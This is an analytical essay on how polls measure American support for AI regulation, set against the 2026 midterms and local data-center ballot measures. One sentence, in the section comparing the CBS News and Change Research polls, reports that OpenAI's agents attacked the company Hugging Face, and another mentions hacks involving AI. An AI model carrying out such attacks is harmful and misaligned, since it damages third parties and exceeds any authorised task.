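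The 79% also looks higher than most of the AI Policy Institute's figures partly because nearly everyone in that poll picked a side. In the institute's three questions that asked voters to support or oppose a single proposal, 15% to 18% weren't sure. Without those voters, support ranged from 72% to 85%, which puts the 79% in the middle. Before comparing two polls, it helps to check how each one treated people without an opinion.

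Some of the support was lukewarm. Participants also rated each proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", and 70% rated tests in advance above 5. At least 9% of participants must have favoured the tests while finding them no better than tolerable. An opposing campaign would probably win these people over first.

Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation, concluded that the public is wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI. The survey supports his conclusion for the proposals it covered, but most of those concern ordinary uses of AI and fake media, and only the treaty was designed to prevent a catastrophe. The arguments against the proposals also described downsides only in general terms, without a price or a length of delay.

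### Who paid for the poll

An organisation that pays for a poll usually decides what to ask and which results to publicise, so an advocate can influence the impression the poll leaves even if the interviews are honest. In *New Polling*, the AI Policy Institute describes its work as educating policymakers and the public about the "urgent need" for policy on AI. Its survey still deserves attention because the institute published the full questions and breakdowns, which allow readers to find the problems described here.

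In support of its methods, the institute also notes that it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023 and that the results were similar. This suggests that its volunteers weren't very different from YouGov's. It doesn't show that the questions were fair, because YouGov used the same wording.

Some of the AI Policy Institute's summaries go further than its data. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, a press release, claims "majority support" for a data center with safeguards. A majority supported it when the only alternative was a data center without safeguards, but support was 47% when people could also refuse to have one. The report also states, above a chart of eight measures, that every oversight measure it tested had at least 65% support among Republicans. The toplines include others with less support, such as government-led standards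 (61%) and shared standards with other countries (49%).

The report also mentions split-sample experiments, in which random groups answer different versions of a question, as they did at YouGov. But nearly the entire sample answered both questions about a ban. Some people may have tried to be consistent with their first answer, or adjusted their second because they noticed that the alternative had improved. Neither could have happened if random groups had each answered only one of the questions.

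Questions from an advocacy group can be much more one-sided than these. In September 2025, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) first asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways within a few years, "for instance" to develop nuclear weapons or blackmail users. Sixty-three percent of adults said yes, which isn't surprising, since the question was only whether this could happen. The survey then asked whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. Respondents had just read about weapons of mass destruction, and neither question included a reason to say no.

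A forced choice can be one-sided too. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, lists a poll in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose "a careful, controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible. The question said the careful approach would keep AI tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Few people want terrorists to have such tools, so the result is weak evidence of how much caution voters want apart from that danger.

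Funding can also influence which results reach the public. Transformer disclosed in its article on the superintelligence poll that the Future of Life Institute donates to its publisher. This gives readers a reason to look for a similar question from a pollster with no position on AI, though it doesn't make the 64% wrong. A company that opposes regulation would deserve the same scrutiny.

The answers to even a well-written question can support opposite headlines. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters who should regulate AI, 50% wanted to let states do it until Congress passes a federal law, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would not allow states to regulate AI at all. The institute added the first two groups and reported that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. A company that wants a single national law could instead add the first and third groups and report that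 66% wanted states to have no authority over AI once Congress has acted.

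## Asking what people would give up

A policy that slows or restricts AI will usually mean that somebody loses something, and support may fall once people hear what the loss is. In a trade-off question, researchers name that loss and ask whether respondents still want the policy. The answers measure the fourth of the six steps from agreement to action, which is backing a measure despite a loss.

Separate ratings of people's aims, like those in the AP-NORC poll, can't show what people would give up. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 US adults from 24–27 September. In it, 81% thought safety should come before innovation, and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. At least half must have held both views, but the published results don't show which they would put first.

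### What the question has to name

A good trade-off question specifies what people would lose, how much of it, who would bear the loss and how likely it is. Many polls name only the loss. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of respondents wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% preferred rapid development despite possible mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The 77% doesn't show how long a delay people would accept, because "slower progress" could mean waiting a week for a better chatbot or ten years for a cancer treatment. The question also made rapid development less attractive by pairing it with possible mistakes.

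A policy's total cost can sound large or small depending on who pays it. A rule that costs $1 billion a year comes to about $4 per American adult. Some people would charge the whole amount to AI companies but object if the companies passed it on to voters like themselves.

Pollsters leave likelihood vague more often than any other element. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research question about stricter rules that meant "potentially ceding" America's lead. Suppose two voters would each accept up to a 30% chance of China taking the lead in return for stricter rules. If one thinks the rules would create a 10% chance and the other thinks 60%, the first will say yes and the second no, even though they are equally willing to take the risk. Their answers don't show whether they differ in willingness or in their estimates of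 the risk. A pollster can fix this by stating a probability or by asking respondents for their own estimate.

Some respondents may not think the United States has a lead to lose. When Gallup asked how the country was doing in AI development, 12% thought it was moving ahead of other countries, 22% thought it was falling behind, 34% thought it was keeping pace and 32% weren't sure. Someone who believes China is already ahead gives up nothing by agreeing to cede the lead, so their support for strict rules isn't evidence that they would accept a real loss.

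The question should describe the benefit as precisely as the cost. For the hypothetical testing rule, the wording could be that new AI products would reach Americans three months later and that the tests would catch about half of all models with dangerous abilities. Giving the delay in months but describing the benefit only as "more safety" would favour the rule's opponents, while a precise benefit with a vague cost would favour its supporters.

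### Four kinds of loss

AI policies may delay useful products, reduce economic growth, let China take the lead or give an international body some control over American decisions. Different people bear these losses, and someone who accepts one may refuse another.

Delayed medicines are the most serious loss for people who are ill. Suppose researchers use AI to find a drug that will save 4,000 lives a year. If the testing rule delays the drug by 90 days, about 1,000 people die who would have lived. The real delay could be much shorter, because researchers can keep working with existing models and the drug still has to be tested in patients. CBS News reports that Americans think AI can lead to medical breakthroughs, but that doesn't show how long they would wait for new treatments.

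Lower growth affects nearly everyone, usually by an amount too small to notice in any one year. If a rule reduced annual growth from 2.5% to 2.4%, the economy would be about 1% smaller after ten years than without it. For a household earning $80,000, that is about $800 a year. A survey question that mentioned a tenth of a percentage point would probably sound much less alarming than one that mentioned $800, although both describe the same loss.

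How a delay would affect America's lead over China depends on the size of the lead and on what China does. A three-month delay for American models would shorten a one-year lead to nine months but turn a two-month lead into a one-month deficit. If China delayed its own models too, the lead might not change. The Los Angeles Times reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call economic growth and competition with China highly important in AI policy. A question that mentions slower growth or a smaller lead over China may therefore divide the parties more than one about delayed products.

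People may object to giving up national control even if it costs no money and causes no delay. In the May poll by Fox News (2026), 51% preferred coordinating with other countries to acting independently, but coordination could mean only sharing test results. A treaty that let foreign inspectors into American data centers, or let an international body block an American model, would take away much more control, and the 51% may not all support that.

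Avoiding one of these losses can mean accepting another. A treaty that bound China would reduce the danger of losing the lead, but the United States would have to accept the same limits. In the Fox News poll, 80% of voters wanted regulation to put the public interest before innovation, so at least 29% must have wanted this and preferred to act independently. If these voters also refuse to fall behind China, it will be hard to write a strict rule that satisfies them.

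### What the 2026 polls asked

Two other polls give context for the Fox News and Change Research results. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March whether light or strict regulation of AI was the bigger risk. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. The table uses the wording of the published accounts, which may paraphrase what respondents read.

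| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service, March | Letting companies develop AI with limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader in AI" is the bigger risk | 43% to 33% |
| Change Research, April | Stricter rules, even if this potentially cedes the lead to China | No stricter rules | A majority for stricter rules |
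| Fox News, May | Protecting the public interest | Promoting innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | More important to develop AI safely and responsibly | More important to stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |

The cautious answer was the most popular every time, but none of these questions specified how much people would have to give up. The word "innovation" in the Fox News poll doesn't even specify which products people would lose or pay more for. The poll's result is best read as a ranking of two aims. Answers differed greatly by age, with 66% of voters under 30 putting the public interest first, compared with 88% of those 65 and over.

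The Napolitan result looks much weaker than the others, largely because 23% of voters weren't sure. If they had been forced to choose, the cautious answer would have needed fewer than a third of them to reach 50%. The poll is therefore compatible with the majority that Change Research found a month later. Napolitan also asked about risk instead of policy, and a voter can think strict rules are the bigger risk to the country's position in AI but still want them to protect children.

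The Reuters/Ipsos poll also asked about slowing AI without naming a cost. On that question, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest weren't sure or didn't answer. Most of the people without a view on the slowdown picked a side when the question mentioned global competition, so the higher support for caution there, 73%, doesn't show that mentioning competition made people more cautious. Among those who gave an opinion, the cautious share was 81% on the slowdown and 76% on safety against staying ahead. At least 10% of adults must have put staying ahead first without calling a slowdown a bad thing, which suggests that some people consider the cost only when a question mentions it.

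The Argument asked about bans, which can require people to give up more than rules do. In its poll from May and June, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing. The magazine notes that these two industries already have the most exposure to AI, and suggests that opinion changes once a danger stops being theoretical. Two industries are limited evidence for that, and manufacturing had lost jobs to machines long before modern AI. Still, the result shows that support for restricting AI depends on what the restriction covers, so a pollster can't use opinion about one industry to predict opinion on a general ban.

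The same poll found that voters would support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI caused some of the widespread problems they fear. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor-in-chief, pointed out that the answer depends on whether people imagine $15,000 or $50,000. Paying every American adult $15,000 a year would cost about $4 trillion, and $50,000 would cost about $13 trillion. Voters who support a basic income may have very different taxes in mind.

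### Slower than now, but faster than China

The CBS News poll of 2,051 adults, which YouGov conducted on 16–18 September, seems to contradict the Change Research survey. Most Americans in the CBS poll wanted to slow AI development and very few wanted to stop it, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. In the Change Research survey in April, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

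The CBS answers are consistent because "slow" is relative to the present pace of American development and "faster than China" is relative to China's pace. Suppose American models improve by 12 points a year on some measure and Chinese models by 8. If the United States slows to 10, it is still moving faster than China. Only a slowdown to below 8 would force people to choose between slowing down and staying faster than China. Change Research asked voters to imagine a case like that, in which they might not be able to have both.

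The CBS News poll therefore shows what people want when they don't have to choose, while the Change Research poll shows what most voters give up when they do. An earlier Change Research survey, of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, supports this reading. A majority wanted stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. Swartz reports that a majority in the same survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development.

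The answers also depend on whether a poll lets people avoid the trade-off. In June 2024, as TIME reported, the AI Policy Institute asked voters how the United States should use its advantage in AI. Half wanted the country to use it to prevent any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and demanding tests, while 23% wanted the United States to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The more popular option let voters keep the advantage and have strict rules, so the result can't show how many would still want the rules if that meant losing the lead.

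The CBS News and Change Research results may still conflict somewhat. A person in the CBS poll might want a slowdown only if America stays ahead, and would then have to reject the stricter rules in the Change Research question. The CBS poll also covered all adults instead of registered voters, and it took place after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, which may have changed opinions. The most direct check would be to ask everyone who wants a slowdown whether they would still want it if China then took the lead.

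Party differences make that check more useful. Republicans in the April survey were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, but more of them wanted it than opposed it, even if it might mean losing the lead. A senator from a Republican state could reasonably take this as permission to support a safety bill, but an opposing campaign could overturn a margin of a few points much more easily than one of 40.

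### Answers that cost nothing

Even when a question states a trade-off precisely, respondents don't have to give anything up. People tend to overstate what they would give up when the choice isn't real. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and researchers measure it by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what the same people, or a separate group, actually pay.

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (James Murphy and colleagues, 2005) pooled 28 such studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35, so in a typical comparison people who said they would pay $135 actually paid $100. The ratio was much higher in some comparisons, so 1.35 isn't a reliable correction for any single survey.

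The studies measured amounts of money, while a poll measures the share of people in favour. These can change very differently, so dividing support for an AI policy by 1.35 would be a mistake. Suppose everyone in a group says they would pay $135 a year for AI testing but would really pay only $100. If the tests cost each person $80 a year, the exaggeration changes nobody's decision. If they cost $120, everyone says they support a policy that nobody would pay for. Hypothetical bias therefore matters most when the cost is close to the limit of what people would pay.

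A law also differs from a purchase because everyone has to pay if it passes. Someone who wouldn't voluntarily give $100 to a testing agency might vote for a law that makes everyone contribute $100, since the agency would then have enough money to operate. For such a person, a poll about a law could be less biased than one about a purchase. But an election campaign also reminds voters of the cost, as the defeats of Washington's carbon proposals show.

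Researchers can reduce the bias in two simple ways. They can warn respondents that people often overstate what they would accept, and ask them to answer as if the policy would really take effect. They can also ask supporters how sure they are, then count only those who are very sure. Both methods can overcorrect, so it is best to report results with and without the adjustment.

### A curve of support against cost

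A single trade-off question shows whether a majority would accept one particular sacrifice. Lawmakers usually need to know how much the majority would give up, because they can still change a bill to reduce the sacrifice. A pollster can find out by describing the same policy to several random groups and naming a different sacrifice to each.

Suppose a pollster splits 4,000 adults into five groups of 800. Everyone reads that a federal agency would test frontier AI models before release. One group reads that this would cause no delay, and the other four read that new AI products, including medical tools, would certainly reach Americans one, three, six or twelve months later, respectively. Nothing else in the question changes. The results in this table are invented.

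| Delay in the question | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| 1 month | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| 3 months | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| 6 months | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| 12 months | 38% | 46% | 16% |

Support falls from 76% to 38% as the delay gets longer. Between six and twelve months, it falls from 54% to 38%, or about 2.7 points a month. At that rate, support drops below half at a delay of about seven and a half months.

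That estimate is rough. Each group has 800 people, which gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If both the 54% and the 38% were too high by that much, the majority would disappear at a delay of just over six months, and if both were too low, it would last until nearly nine. The calculation also assumes that support falls in a straight line between the two delays. A pollster could get a more exact answer by adding a group at nine months. The 4-point drop between no delay and one month is too small to distinguish from chance.

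Supporters lose their majority at seven and a half months, but they are still well ahead of opponents then because 16% aren't sure. Opponents outnumber supporters at twelve months and, by the same straight-line method, catch up with them at about ten and a half. The point where opponents catch up could matter more in a referendum, where people without an opinion may not vote. A legislator who wants to claim that most constituents support a bill needs the point where the majority is lost.

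The limit can come sooner if some supporters are unsure. Suppose that 64% support the rule at three months, but only three-quarters of them say they are very sure. Firm support would then be 48%, so a majority for the bill would already depend on people who might change their minds. A careful reader of these invented figures would conclude that a majority accepts the delay under the 90-day testing rule, but that a good campaign against it could win.

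The curve can also show what general concern about AI contributes to support. Suppose 59% of the sample agree with the CAIS statement, and support among them is 8 points above the overall figure at every length of delay. Support among everyone else must then be about 11.5 points below it. Each month of delay reduces support equally in both groups, but majority support lasts until about ten and a half months among those who agree with the statement and less than four months among the rest. Concern can therefore increase the delay that a majority will accept without making people less sensitive to each added month.

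Each kind of loss needs its own curve, because a month's delay and a percentage point of growth have no common unit. Testing all four losses at five levels would require 20 groups. With 4,000 people, each group would have only 200, with a margin of error of about seven points. A pollster with a fixed budget would learn more by testing only the loss that opponents are most likely to campaign on.

None of the AI polls in this comparison randomly assigned people to see costs of different sizes, although an academic study outside the comparison may have done so. YouGov's 2023 experiment randomly varied the arguments that people read, and Lundgren and Tallberg varied the features of proposals, but neither tested one policy at several levels of cost.

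A survey by America's New Majority Project comes closer in one respect to asking what people would give up, because it repeated a question after raising a possible loss. Voters first chose between policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible and policies that limit development. They then considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and answered again. Support for rapid development rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits.

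The increase suggests that a Chinese lead matters to a sizeable minority. But the same voters answered both times, and answering once may have affected their second answer. The survey also didn't say how likely a Chinese lead was or how long it would last. If it had randomly assigned voters to read that limits would create a 10%, 30% or 60% chance of China taking the lead, the answers could have shown how much risk voters would accept before the 50% figure fell.

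## Measuring priority and action

A voter may accept a 90-day wait for safer AI models and still re-elect a senator who opposes the testing rule, because she agrees with the senator about taxes. Her support for the rule then puts no electoral pressure on the senator. Ranking a policy high and acting on it are the last two of the six steps from agreement to action.

### Why legislators don't just follow majorities

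Salience is how highly people rank an issue among those they want dealt with or vote on. Suppose that, of 1,000 constituents, 700 favour the testing rule and 200 oppose it. Suppose also that 2% of the supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 15% of the opponents, perhaps because the opponents work for companies that the rule would slow down. A legislator who backs the rule gains 14 votes and loses 30, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one.

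Research on how policy responds to opinion fits this reasoning. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated support for 39 policies in the US states, on subjects such as abortion, health care and education. States where a policy had more support were more likely to have adopted it, but policy matched majority opinion in the state only about half the time. Salience was one of the strongest influences on whether it matched. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro had found a similar pattern nationally in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983). Between 1935 and 1979, policy tended to move in the same direction as opinion, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Neither study could vary salience at random. Issues that people care about also get more news coverage and campaigning, which may account for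 some of the apparent effect of salience.

Blocking a bill in Congress is also easier than passing one. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 Senate votes. A spokesman for a campaign group that favours light regulation made this point about AI after the 2026 elections, according to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit.

### What people rank and what they rate

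Navigator Research asks Americans to pick five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who picked AI tripled in ten months.

| Survey | AI among the top five |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

No other issue in the series grew as much during the year. Over the same ten months, the share who wanted more regulation of AI rose only from 60% to 66%. So most people who newly ranked AI as a priority had probably wanted regulation already and only later came to think it urgent.

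In October, AI was still far behind inflation and the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%), and about level with crime and taxes. At least 45% of adults must have wanted more regulation of AI but named five other issues. Whether AI's 21% is high also depends on the length of the list. If people picked five issues at random from a list of 20, each issue would get 25%.

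The rise from 16% to 21% looks real, since the margin of error for that change would be about 3.5 points with samples of 1,000 people. NDTV Profit links the growth in concern during 2026 to a backlash against data centers and a series of hacks involving AI, so people may rank AI lower again once there is less such news.

Importance ratings produce very different results. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that in an NBC News exit poll of voters in the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, 23% called data centers "crucial" to their vote and 33% called them a "major" factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same total, 56%, but for "AI and data centers". With the longer wording, someone worried about her electricity bill and someone worried about extinction could both answer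 "crucial".

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that over half of voters considered AI data centers a major factor. This probably isn't independent confirmation. CBS News disclosed that one research company, SSRS, polled the 2025 elections for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC. If the networks kept that arrangement, their 2026 results come from the same interviews.

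When voters have to choose between issues, very few choose AI. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1% of the electorate called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress. It also cites a Gallup poll in which AI and data centers ranked tenth of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, on his post-election survey. When Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last among the options, at 1%.

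| Poll | What respondents did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October | Picked five priorities for the government | 21% |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Named the most important issue in their vote | Less than 1% |
| Network exit poll, November | Rated AI and data centers as a factor in their vote | 56% "crucial" or "major" |
| Cygnal, after the election | Chose what had driven their vote | 1% |

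These results are compatible. If every voter decided mainly on the cost of living and ranked AI second, all of them could call AI a major factor and none would choose it from the list. Respondents can also rate as many issues highly as they like, as with the aims in the AP-NORC poll. In an overview of early exit polls by CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten voters considered government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. At least 46% of voters must therefore have called both corruption and AI major factors.

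Lists have the opposite fault, because people may choose a broader issue that includes the one they care about. In WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), Isabel Nissley reports that residents connected data centers with affordability because they feared that the facilities' enormous electricity use would raise their bills. Those residents would probably choose "cost of living" from a list, so Cygnal's 1% may leave out many people who voted partly on data centers.

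In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who made data centers central to his campaign, beat the Republican Jon Husted by 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). If 1% of voters had switched from Husted to Brown because of AI, the margin would have moved by two points, less than half of Brown's lead. Cygnal's figure is national, and AI may have moved more votes in Ohio than elsewhere, but the exit polls give little sign of that. Despite Brown's campaign and 21 local votes on data centers, 55% of Ohio voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, about the same share as nationwide.

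### From an intention to a signature

Saying that AI influenced one's vote takes no effort, and pollsters cannot check whether it is true. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) compared what people said they would do with what they then did. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024 about the effect of automation and AI on jobs and the economy. It did not cover extinction or loss of control.

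The researchers randomly divided respondents into four groups. One group read nothing. The others read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician, which came in three versions:

- The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI.
- The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced version called the future uncertain, mentioned both possibilities and promised to do both.

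Respondents had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could go on. They then said whether they thought politicians should intervene and whether they were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. Each petition matched the position in one of the statements. On the last screen of the survey, respondents who had chosen a petition could follow a link to sign it.

In the group that read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

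| Statement | Want intervention | Willing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

The last row matters most for campaigners. The pessimistic statement persuaded more people that politicians should act, but it didn't make people noticeably more willing to do anything themselves. A campaign that measured only demand for intervention would have counted this as a clear success.

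Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation. This is slightly broader than their results, since only the optimistic and balanced statements clearly reduced willingness to sign. The effects are also small. The figures for the optimistic statement imply a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the real drop could be anywhere from half a point to more than five. The drop came from people who previously had no clear view of AI's effect on jobs, perhaps because a politician's argument made the subject look more complicated than they had thought.

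When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, demand for intervention no longer varied with the statements they had read. Half of these respondents said they had become politically active on the topic or would in future, but most of that half meant talking to family, friends and colleagues.

The biggest drop came between intention and action. Across all four groups, almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who said they would. The people who signed also had different views from those who only said they would. In the group that read nothing, more than a quarter of those willing to sign chose the optimistic petition, but it received only 12% of the actual signatures. The balanced petition received 52% and the pessimistic one 36%.

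Part of the drop comes from the way the survey worked. Battiston and colleagues wanted to show the link as soon as people had chosen a petition, but the polling company didn't allow it. People therefore had to answer several more questions, then leave the survey for another website and sign publicly. The researchers also couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment measures the statements' effect on intentions but not on signing.

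Whether 3% is low depends on how many people would sign a petition on another issue under the same conditions. If a petition on rents at the end of the same survey also got 3%, the figure would reflect how people respond to petitions more than how they respond to AI. If it got 12%, the gap between intention and action would be unusually large for AI. The study made no such comparison. By one measure 3% is a lot, since the same rate across the whole US population would produce 6.8 million signatures.

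Battiston and colleagues argue that their results help explain why political parties said so little about AI. Most voters held moderate views on the subject, so populist parties had little to gain from an extreme position, and nobody knew which groups of workers would win or lose. Two years later, many American politicians were campaigning on the issue, mainly by opposing data centers.

### The local votes of November 2026

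Votes are better evidence of action than petitions because they are more often binding and turnout is far higher. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 local contests on data centers on 3 November. Voters sided with more limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, and Mills reports that they rejected 13 that would have supported or helped construction.

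Ohio had 21 of the contests and Illinois seven. The other 13 were in California, Florida, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin. Other trackers give slightly different totals because they use different inclusion rules. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), for example, includes a voter-approval requirement if it was written to stop a data center.

The measures varied widely in strength. Of the 27 that passed, five were full bans and 12 were partial bans. Many of the partial bans, including those in the Ohio cities of Conneaut and Defiance, apply only to data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, about as much electricity as 20,000 American homes. Others, including several in Illinois, only advise officials. One Wisconsin community will require voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center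 measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Some restrictions expire after a set period, such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects already approved (National Law Review, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026).

The 11 bans in Ohio passed with an average of about 73% of the vote, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. The towns weren't a random sample, so these results don't represent the whole state. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures nationwide began as citizen initiatives, which reach the ballot only where enough residents sign a petition. Towns where people welcome data centers, or have never thought about them, rarely hold such a vote. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, only 55% of adults across the state opposed data centers in their communities.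 Another October poll, by Bowling Green State University, found 71% in favour of a temporary statewide ban on new construction. The wording may explain much of the difference between the polls, since a temporary ban is easier to accept.

#### The exception in North Dakota

The only contest the industry's opponents lost was in Harwood, a town of about 800 people near Fargo. The Straits Times' *US midterms* (2026) reports that residents gathered signatures for a measure to slow industrial developments after a company began building a large data center there. About three-quarters of the roughly 430 voters rejected it. The mayor and the chamber of commerce had campaigned against the measure, and a councilman warned that the company might take its site out of the town's boundaries, along with the tax revenue. The organiser also blamed the town's description of his measure on the ballot, saying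 that even he would have voted no based on that language.

The vote in one small town isn't enough to determine which of these reasons decided the result. But Harwood's voters faced a specific local loss, which officials they knew explained to them, much as a good trade-off question describes a specific loss. In most of the other towns, voters were deciding about data centers that nobody had built yet, so losing the tax revenue was harder to picture.

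The 27 successful measures also differ from Washington State's votes on carbon pricing, where the majority voted every time to keep the existing law. Voters will evidently change the law when the cost falls mainly on companies from elsewhere. They may also have felt they were preventing a change, since a ban on data centers keeps a town as it is.

### Candidates and campaign money

Two networks of political groups with opposing views on AI regulation spent heavily in the 2026 elections. Public First, funded partly by Anthropic, supports stricter regulation and says it spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, funded by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other technology investors, wants light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million.

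The success rates of Leading the Future and Public First are nearly useless as a measure of public opinion. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won (85%), with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, and a group that funds only candidates who are sure to win will have a perfect record even if it changes no votes.

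The advertising is another reason for caution. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject of AI, so a voter could see dozens of them without learning that the race had anything to do with AI policy. Money from Leading the Future also did not guarantee that a candidate agreed with its aims. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

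The networks' most expensive fight was the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who cared about AI safety could choose either man, so the result shows very little about how many such voters there were. Legislators may still have learned from the race that writing an AI law can attract millions of dollars in opposition.

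Two other legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, won seats in Congress in November with Public First's help. Their victories show that a legislator can regulate AI and still win. Voters may not have rewarded them for it, though, since both were Democrats in a year when their party won control of both chambers.

Leading the Future also lost the competitive November race on which it spent the most. It spent more than $4 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Her loss is harder to dismiss than most because the state is strongly Republican. But in a tally of the closest races that Stan cites from Fortune, most Republicans lost whether Leading the Future or Public First funded them. Party seems to have mattered more than which side of the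 AI debate paid for the advertisements.

### A mandate for AI rules or a revolt against data centers

Some observers read the elections as a verdict on AI. Investment strategist Aidan Yao told Reuters that they looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump, and a co-founder of Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Another reading is that residents of some towns objected to particular buildings, while the rest of the country voted on the economy and the president. Exit polls from CBS News (2026) point to economic frustration and a rejection of Trump's policies, which supports the second part of this reading.

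The evidence lets us distinguish opposition to data centers from the swing towards Democrats. By 11 August, voters had decided four local measures and favoured greater limits in all four (Ballotpedia, 2026), so the pattern began before the November elections. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions. In the exit polls, 76% of voters, including most Republicans, opposed a new data center in their community. Those Republicans still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so their opposition didn't decide their vote for Congress.

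CBS News also reports that most opponents of data centers backed Democrats and that this opposition helped Democratic candidates. The first claim is weak evidence for the second unless Democratic candidates did worse among other voters. Even then, people who already favored Democrats may have been more inclined to oppose data centers.

The candidates' positions make the results even harder to interpret. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long controlled. But in Texas, the defeated Republican, Greg Abbott, had also announced a halt to new permits. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause in name only and promised a moratorium. Both candidates claimed to be restraining data centers, so Texas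 voters may have picked the one whose claim they believed.

Separating views of data centers from views of AI in general is harder. The reasons Ohio residents gave WVXU were mostly local, such as electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials, and several of these could apply to a warehouse or a steel mill. Other evidence suggests that views of AI itself also matter. In the exit polls, people who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. In Cygnal's focus groups, people described data centers as "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance.

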